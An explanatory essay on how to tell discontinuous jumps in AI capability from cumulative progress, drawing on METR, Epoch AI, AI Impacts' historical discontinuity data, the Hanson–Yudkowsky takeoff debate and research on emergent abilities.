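# How to judge whether an AI capability is a discontinuous advance or cumulative progress

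## What does it mean to call an AI advance discontinuous or cumulative?

Historians of technology distinguish inventions that break with earlier practice from inventions that extend it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the distinction is actively disputed because governments and companies plan differently for a field that moves in foreseeable steps than for one that moves in sudden jumps. In the loosest sense, an advance is discontinuous if it departs from what came before, and cumulative if it consists of many contributions, mostly by different people, each building on earlier ones.

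A chart from November 2026 shows how one event can be described as both discontinuous and cumulative. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict code they had never seen from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They called this "a very striking acceleration", and a reader of the chart could easily conclude that OpenAI had made a breakthrough.

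In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that the improvement was the delayed result of ordinary work. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this kind of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power that was already available. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. The two readings fit the same numbers on the chart but differ on where the improvement came from.

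### Three claims in one word

"Discontinuous" can carry a statistical claim, a claim about origin or a causal claim, and people often slide between them.

In the statistical sense, an advance is discontinuous if it lies off the past trend. Checking this takes only a record of earlier results and a rule for extending it. In the sense of origin, an advance is discontinuous if it owes little to existing shared knowledge, so an investigator has to trace the ideas behind it rather than scores. In the causal sense, which is the newest, the claim is that AI itself produced the advance. This calls for a counterfactual test, in which an investigator works out what would have happened if the AI tools had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

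If gw is right, OpenAI's chart is discontinuous only in the statistical sense. The error fell far faster than before, but people did the research in the usual way. A broader finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is similar. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Human researchers developed that technique from existing ones.

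Conversely, a smooth trend can depend on original ideas that aren't visible in the trend itself. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace only by overcoming one physical obstacle after another with inventions such as new materials, transistors of a new shape and, eventually, the use of extreme ultraviolet light to print the patterns.

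AI can also do work that involves no new idea. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that in April 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The AI clearly did the work, so the causal claim holds for the fixes themselves. But fixing bugs draws on what programmers already know, and we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic's models as a whole departed from their trend.

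Mixing the senses leads to tests that can contradict each other. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is still in a "normal-science" regime. One is statistical and checks whether simple scaling models still predict performance. Another is causal and checks whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. The other three concern governance, resources and how fast society adapts. Suppose that AI systems took over their own training and performance kept rising exactly as the scaling models predict. AI would then meet the statistical test for normal science but fail the causal one. Makrehchi concludes that AI is both evolutionary and revolutionary. That may be true, but it seems paradoxical partly because one word is being used for different things.

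Even the claim about origin is a matter of degree. Anthropic names two advances as rare "eureka!" moments between long stretches of incremental work: the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each input. But researchers had published the mixture-of-experts idea by 1991, long before anyone built a large language model with it.

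### What goes into AI progress

Four inputs recur in every explanation of why models improve.

Compute is the informal word for the processing power and hardware that developers need to build and run AI systems. Developers get more of it by buying more or better chips, or by running their chips for longer. There is a hardware overhang when a new method could immediately use computing power that already exists, and gw's explanation of OpenAI's chart relies on one.

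Data is the material a model learns from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which developers reward the model for good results, the data also includes tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Methods are the designs and procedures that turn compute and data into a capable model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by these efficiency gains. A developer who uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

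Researchers choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Their work is the input through which AI can feed back into its own development, since a better model may speed up the people who build its successor or take over some of their tasks. The factor by which AI tools raise researchers' output is called uplift.

### What the measures measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Benchmarks are easy to understand, but they stop showing further progress once models score near 100 per cent. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

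The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. The choice of benchmarks matters, and the writer Benjamin Todd discusses how the two indexes may differ in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps), while mathematics accounts for more of the upper end of Epoch's.

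METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Anthropic says it now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. The company's examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The time horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first of those years and three times in the second. Taken alone, these examples would suggest a slowdown, which shows the risk of inferring a trend from a few chosen models.

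OpenAI's chart shows pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better. A fall of 0.022 means that the model typically gives the right token about 2 per cent more probability, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 per cent more. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that training on prediction has already produced, and proposes pretraining loss as a common yardstick for developers.

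The measures can give different results for the same pair of models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't change the base model's loss. Any claim that an advance is off the trend therefore needs to specify the measure.

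### A jump and a change of slope

Within the statistical sense, a jump is a one-time rise well above what the past trend predicted, and an acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In the formula for a straight line, y = a + bt, a jump raises a and an acceleration raises b. The invented scores below start from the same trend of 10 points a year.

| Year | Old trend | Jump | Acceleration | Stall, then catch-up |
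|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 7 | 70 | 100 | 110 | 70 |

The jump in year 4 puts the score 30 points above the old trend, or three years ahead at the earlier rate. Progress then continues at 10 points a year, so the lead stays at 30. With the acceleration, the lead is only 10 points in year 4 but grows every year. Both scores reach 90 in year 6, so someone who tested only in years 3 and 6 could not tell the two patterns apart. The last column could mislead in a different way, because its 30-point rise between years 5 and 6 only returns the score to the old trend.

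Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's figures, which makes the change an acceleration by construction. On gw's account, the change would look more like the last column, and the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

The scale of the chart also matters. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and each doubling adds more hours than the last. The trend is still steady, because it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. The slope changes only if the doubling time changes. Doubling every four months, for example, is eightfold growth a year.

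### Where the dispute comes from

The debate over sudden and gradual progress is older than any of these measures. The statistician I. J. Good set out its central argument in 1965. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good adds that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. This idea is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems improve AI systems, which then become better at making further improvements. The argument gives a reason to expect this feedback, but it does not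 establish how strong the feedback would be or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap on blogs in 2008, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own design would also change the process that improves it. Evolution had built better animals without much changing how evolution works, and people had built better technology with brains that stayed the same. He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, its distance over time forms a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve. For an AI that puts much of its effort into improving itself, he expected a curve "either flat (below a certain threshold)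 or FOOM (above that threshold)", "foom" being his word for a very rapid rise.

Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group with a head start could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, his looked well placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". This is a claim about where advances come from, and Hanson drew from it a conclusion about how fast they come. The case is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because Engelbart's tools never altered the minds of the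 people who used them. Hanson's better reply to that point was that the ability to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully.

Hanson argued for gradual progress but expected the first powerful AIs to be uploaded human brains. His version of the argument came to seem less relevant as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual progress. He reasoned that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He expected this "slow takeoff", and his test for it is whether world output doubles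 over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Yudkowsky objected that a precursor can have nearly all the parts of a design and almost none of its effect. For example, a nuclear pile just short of the critical point contains nearly everything a working reactor does but yields hardly any power. The objection is compatible with Christiano's premise that worse versions come first, but it casts doubt on the inference that a slightly worse design has an only slightly smaller effect. Whether that inference holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between abilities.

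The distinction matters to governments because gradual change gives them warning. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow, and they call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant early indicator. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who in October 2025 described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

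People on the other side of the argument also use Hanson's premise. Anthropic agrees that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. But it adds that Claude now does this kind of work well. If the field advances through thousands of small insights, and machines can supply many of them quickly, then progress could be cumulative in origin and still accelerate sharply.

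## How far above the past trend must an advance be to count as a jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, results last substantially revised in 2020) addressed this question with historical data. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often other technologies had jumped before guessing whether AI would. It compiled records for ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and much else, and measured every advance in years of past progress, meaning the time the earlier trend would have needed to get equally far.

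### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers choose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect its record values over time. For each new record they decide what trend the earlier records followed, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and work out its rate. Then they calculate:

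jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the metric had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 200 ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress at that rate. Only five years have passed, so the new record is a jump of 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

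AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. The jump counts as "robust" if the new record clearly departs from an established trend, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a matter of the researcher's judgement. A record can be decades ahead of the best guess of the trend and still fail this check, because many lines can fit a few scattered data points.

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For decades the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 a new ceramic material reached roughly 30 kelvin, and the next year a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, passed 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that rise of about 60 kelvin would have taken 146 years, so YBa2Cu3O7 was about 145 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts, using more exact temperatures, puts the jump at 140 years and judges it robust. It did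 not judge the 1986 material's 26-year jump robust, because the earlier records were uneven. After 1987 the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate a 60-kelvin rise would be only about ten years of progress.

The formula starts from the last record, so catching up after a stall doesn't count as a jump. In the stall-and-catch-up column of the earlier table, the score reached 30 in year 3 and didn't improve again until year 6, when it rose to 60. That 30-point gain equals three years of progress at the past rate and came three years after the last record, so the jump is zero.

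### What AI Impacts found

The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They came from a Facebook question, a Quora question, a bounty on its website, personal contacts and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It investigated those it could find data for, which left 38 trends (37 by one count in Grace's (2020) summary of the results). Ten events produced large, robust jumps.

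| Year | Advance | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
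| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced moderate robust jumps. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of a best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for the gap to mean much. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a large robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

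AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound on the odds that a given technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The sample is also lopsided, since four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend (including jumps that weren't robust) for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for all other metrics. She leaves open whether jumps are also rarer in metrics that people work harder to improve. If they are, a jump on an obscure AI benchmark should surprise us less than one on a benchmark that every developer competes on.

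Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. It is also harder to distinguish a lasting change in rate from noise than to measure a single jump.

### Choices that change the verdict

Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the metric. In 1858 the fastest ships took about nine days to carry a message between New York and London. The first telegraph cable sent 98 words in 16 hours, or about six words an hour. A message of 140 characters, roughly 25 words, would have taken about four hours, which gives the jump of 2,085 years. But a letter of 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, so the cable was no faster than a ship for messages that long.

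Whether nuclear weapons count as a jump also depends on the metric. They were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. An air force that has to carry the bomb would reasonably care about the first metric, and a mining company about the second.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the type of curve fitted to the past trend. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2, and early atomic bombs reached about 4,500. If the earlier rise was linear, at 0.0015 a year, the bomb arrived three million years early. If it was exponential, doubling every 500 years, the bomb was about eleven doublings ahead, or some 5,600 years. (The 7,000 in the table comes from fuller data.) The number of years is almost meaningless here, but the bomb is clearly a jump on either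 curve.

It is unclear whether the Great Eastern counts as a jump, because the size of her lead depends on the curve fitted to the past trend. She was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared her with the trend for Royal Navy warships because it had no long data series for ships in general. A linear or exponential fit puts her about 400 years ahead. But the warship trend was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve she was only 11 to 13 years early. AI Impacts normally uses only lines and exponentials and doesn't search for a better fit. That seems sensible, because someone who picks a curve after seeing the data can make almost any jump disappear.

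Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on how much of the past the trend covers. Fitting one straight line to all land speed records gives no jumps of ten years or more, but splitting the records into several shorter trends gives four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

Gaps in the data can make slow progress look sudden. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the past trend, while Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 appears to be 10 to 25 years ahead. The most likely reason is that historians know little about the machines in between. AI data can have similar gaps because companies keep some models private, so a series of public releases can miss intermediate steps.

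Finally, a metric can jump because it has a threshold built into it. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners would reach by about 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, the plane would have been roughly six years ahead of ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic speed record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When that happened in 1919, the record jumped, although planes had been getting faster step by step for sixteen years.

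### Chess, image recognition and Go

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the Elo rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the available points. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, and the biggest departure was a jump of about four years in 2008. That jump was partly due to faster computers, which the testers introduced just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, which gives some idea of the margin of error.

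Once chess programs neared perfect play, their ratings could hardly show a large jump. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites an estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600. The best program on its graph was rated about 3,400, and ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so even a perfect player would have been only about four years ahead of the trend. Any metric with a ceiling has the same problem when scores get close to it, as on a benchmark where models already score 95 per cent.

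The other AI trend is in image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning. It was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was based on two years of results.

This result depends heavily on the ten-year bar, which suits slow fields such as pyramid building better than software. METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete. At its older doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress would be about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If one model managed one-hour tasks, the next would have to manage tasks of about seventy working years for AI Impacts to call the jump even moderate. In a field this fast, a two-year jump could overturn a government's plans and still be too small to appear in the investigation's tables.

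AlphaGo is the most disputed AI case. Google DeepMind's program beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, the following March. AI Impacts did not measure Go as one of its trends, but Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level. A slow rise could still include a jump near the end, and the president of the British Go Association called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

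Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, compared AlphaGo's win with the past trend in computer Go. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from past results and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage judged to be one year off. Progress slowed after 2011, then picked up shortly before AlphaGo's win, when rival programs also adopted neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule".

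He also doubted that the earlier trend was a fair comparison. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than was reported for any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's own tests, changing the hardware alone moved the rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was at best slightly stronger than its rivals. AlphaGo also had an unusually large team of 15 to 20 people, and it learned from a big collection of human games, which its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not need.

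These adjustments change what is being measured. A trend in the strength of the best available program should include the hardware, because a person playing AlphaGo faces the whole cluster of processors. Measuring progress in methods means excluding the hardware, which removes much of the jump. Brundage thought some gain would probably remain on equal hardware, but he had no direct comparison. On the published evidence, AlphaGo was a jump of a few years in playing strength and a smaller jump, of unknown size, in methods.

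### Emergent abilities

With language models, the same dispute arose over size instead of time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. A later model, PaLM, did better than chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

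Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If each token has a chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. As p climbs steadily from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply, from 0.1 to 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 per cent. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchersgave credit for addition answers with some correct digits, the models improved gradually and predictably with size.

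Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, the models' loss on the correct answer fell as the models got larger, even while the ordinary score stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because similar jumps occurred in classification tasks, where the answers are too short for small errors to accumulate.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports that doubt. It gave models multiple-choice exams at many points during training and replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. A gradual fall in loss can therefore bring a fairly sudden gain in ability, even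 under continuous scoring.

A single model may also land above the trend by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the point at which an ability appears varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting values. The sudden gains coincided with the model learning particular attention patterns, which control what earlier text it draws on. By altering a few of the components responsible, the researchers could bring out an ability before the model would otherwise have acquired it. Larger models learned these patterns sooner on average. A chart with one model at each size may therefore show a jump where an average over many runs would show a gradual rise.

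Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey this research and conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They also warn that a model's overall loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because the abilities arrive at different times and the loss averages over them. A smooth pretraining loss curve is therefore weak evidence that no ability appeared suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence, such as using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump.

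A jump that fails these checks is less credible, but it can still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from an answer that is 80 per cent right, so the strict score may be the best guide to when the model becomes useful, even though it is a poor guide to how the model is learning.

### Can weak precursors always be found afterwards?

The same tension appears in the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI to come first. Critics object that a historian can find weak precursors for nearly anything once it has succeeded. Cars existed for years while horses did most of the work, and a chart of car performance over those years might look smooth. But what mattered to a horse breeder was when cars became good enough to replace horses.

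In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go, the same point he makes about the nuclear pile. AlphaGo had many technical precursors, he says, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

Defenders of continuity can accept much of this. Their claim is about performance, so a precursor that has most of the parts but hardly any of the effect counts against it. Naming the metric in advance, and choosing one that people were already working to improve, prevents anyone from picking precursors with hindsight. For example, AI Impacts has not investigated whether AlphaZero, which learned several board games with one system, was a jump, but says the answer would matter more if people had previously worked on playing many games with the same system.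 It also sets aside cases in which a metric rises above zero for the first time, because this happens with every new product.

The defenders' other reply is that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, improve faster and eventually overtake them. Plotting the new method separately often makes this predictable. Grace argues that the jump in speed that came with ballistic missiles was foreseeable, since rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and any rocket able to cross an ocean had to be extremely fast. AI Impacts reasons that an ability important enough to transform the economy would also move some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

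That last argument is the weakest, because broad measures lag while companies adopt a new tool, and an average over the whole economy can hide the collapse of one trade. Naming the metrics in advance is a better safeguard, provided they measure both the underlying skill and the effect people care about.

A smooth trend in skill can still produce an abrupt change in results. On the Elo scale, a program that scores a quarter of the points against the human champion has to gain about 400 rating points to score three quarters. At computer chess's pace of 50 points a year, that takes eight years. If the trend were ten times as steep, it would take less than ten months, without any jump in the ratings.

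## How can a lasting change of pace be told from noise?

One record score can reveal a jump, but it takes several to reveal a change of pace. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before the spring of 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Three months after a change of that size, the new trend line is less than 2 points above the old one. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single recent model often spans 5 or 6 points, so the next release could score above the old line by luck, or below it even if progress has sped up. After a year the gap is 7 points and several more models have come out, which makes the two lines easier to tell apart.

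### One scale for many benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, none lasts long enough to measure a slope over several years. Newer, harder benchmarks can't fill in the earlier part of the record either. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is on the same scale:

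score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise once models reach the benchmark's difficulty. With α_b = 2, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 99.8 per cent at three units and 99.97 per cent at four. Going from three units to four is as large a gain in capability as going from zero to one, which raises the score from 50 to 88 per cent, but the benchmark can no longer measure it.

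A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The ECI uses the same method on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and includes only models with at least four benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

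The common scale also guards against overestimating the pace of progress. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, α_b is high, and a modest gain in capability can take models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. When models master several benchmarks in quick succession, this may therefore reflect how people wrote the questions more than the pace of AI. The fit does not use release dates, so if capability turns out to rise along a fairly straight line over time, the method has not forced that result.

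A single capability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies across kinds of task. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Developers might also train for well-known tests, which could make progress appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks the companies ignore. Models looked more capable on the published benchmarks by two to three months of progress, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

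### Which curve predicts the next models?

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so a close fit is poor evidence of acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested which of eight curves best predicted results left out of the fitting.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group, but reasoning models may start higher and rise faster |
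| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores of the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process.

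Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress even when capability rises no faster per month. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that months with many releases didn't count more. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then fit best. The main conclusions held in every check.

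Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best across the three, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, though. The test is good evidence that the pace rose, but it can't be used to determine whether the pace rose once or is still rising, and the forecasts differ greatly between the two cases.

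WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL works best. Progress in other areas, such as writing or legal judgement, may have followed a different trend.

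### The break of 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to data up to December 2025, testing 5,000 possible dates for the break. In the best fit, the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year on 8 April 2024. The exact date is misleading because the analysis used only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90 per cent range for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The broken line scored better than a straight one in about 90 per cent of the resamples on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80 per cent on a stricter one.

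The same kind of analysis, applied to METR's time horizon, found that progress was 40 per cent faster from October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old set the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

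Small differences in doubling time soon lead to very different forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster was unsure whether the faster trend was real and raised the central guess to 24 hours. Doubling every 89 days for a year would have turned five hours into more than 80.

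The main reason to credit reasoning models with the faster pace is that, for a few months, developers released them alongside ordinary models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024. Two months later, GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored only 137.6. On the trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, the first reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the ordinary ones, which is about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. That is a tiny jump by AI Impacts' standards, but the trend was steeper afterwards.

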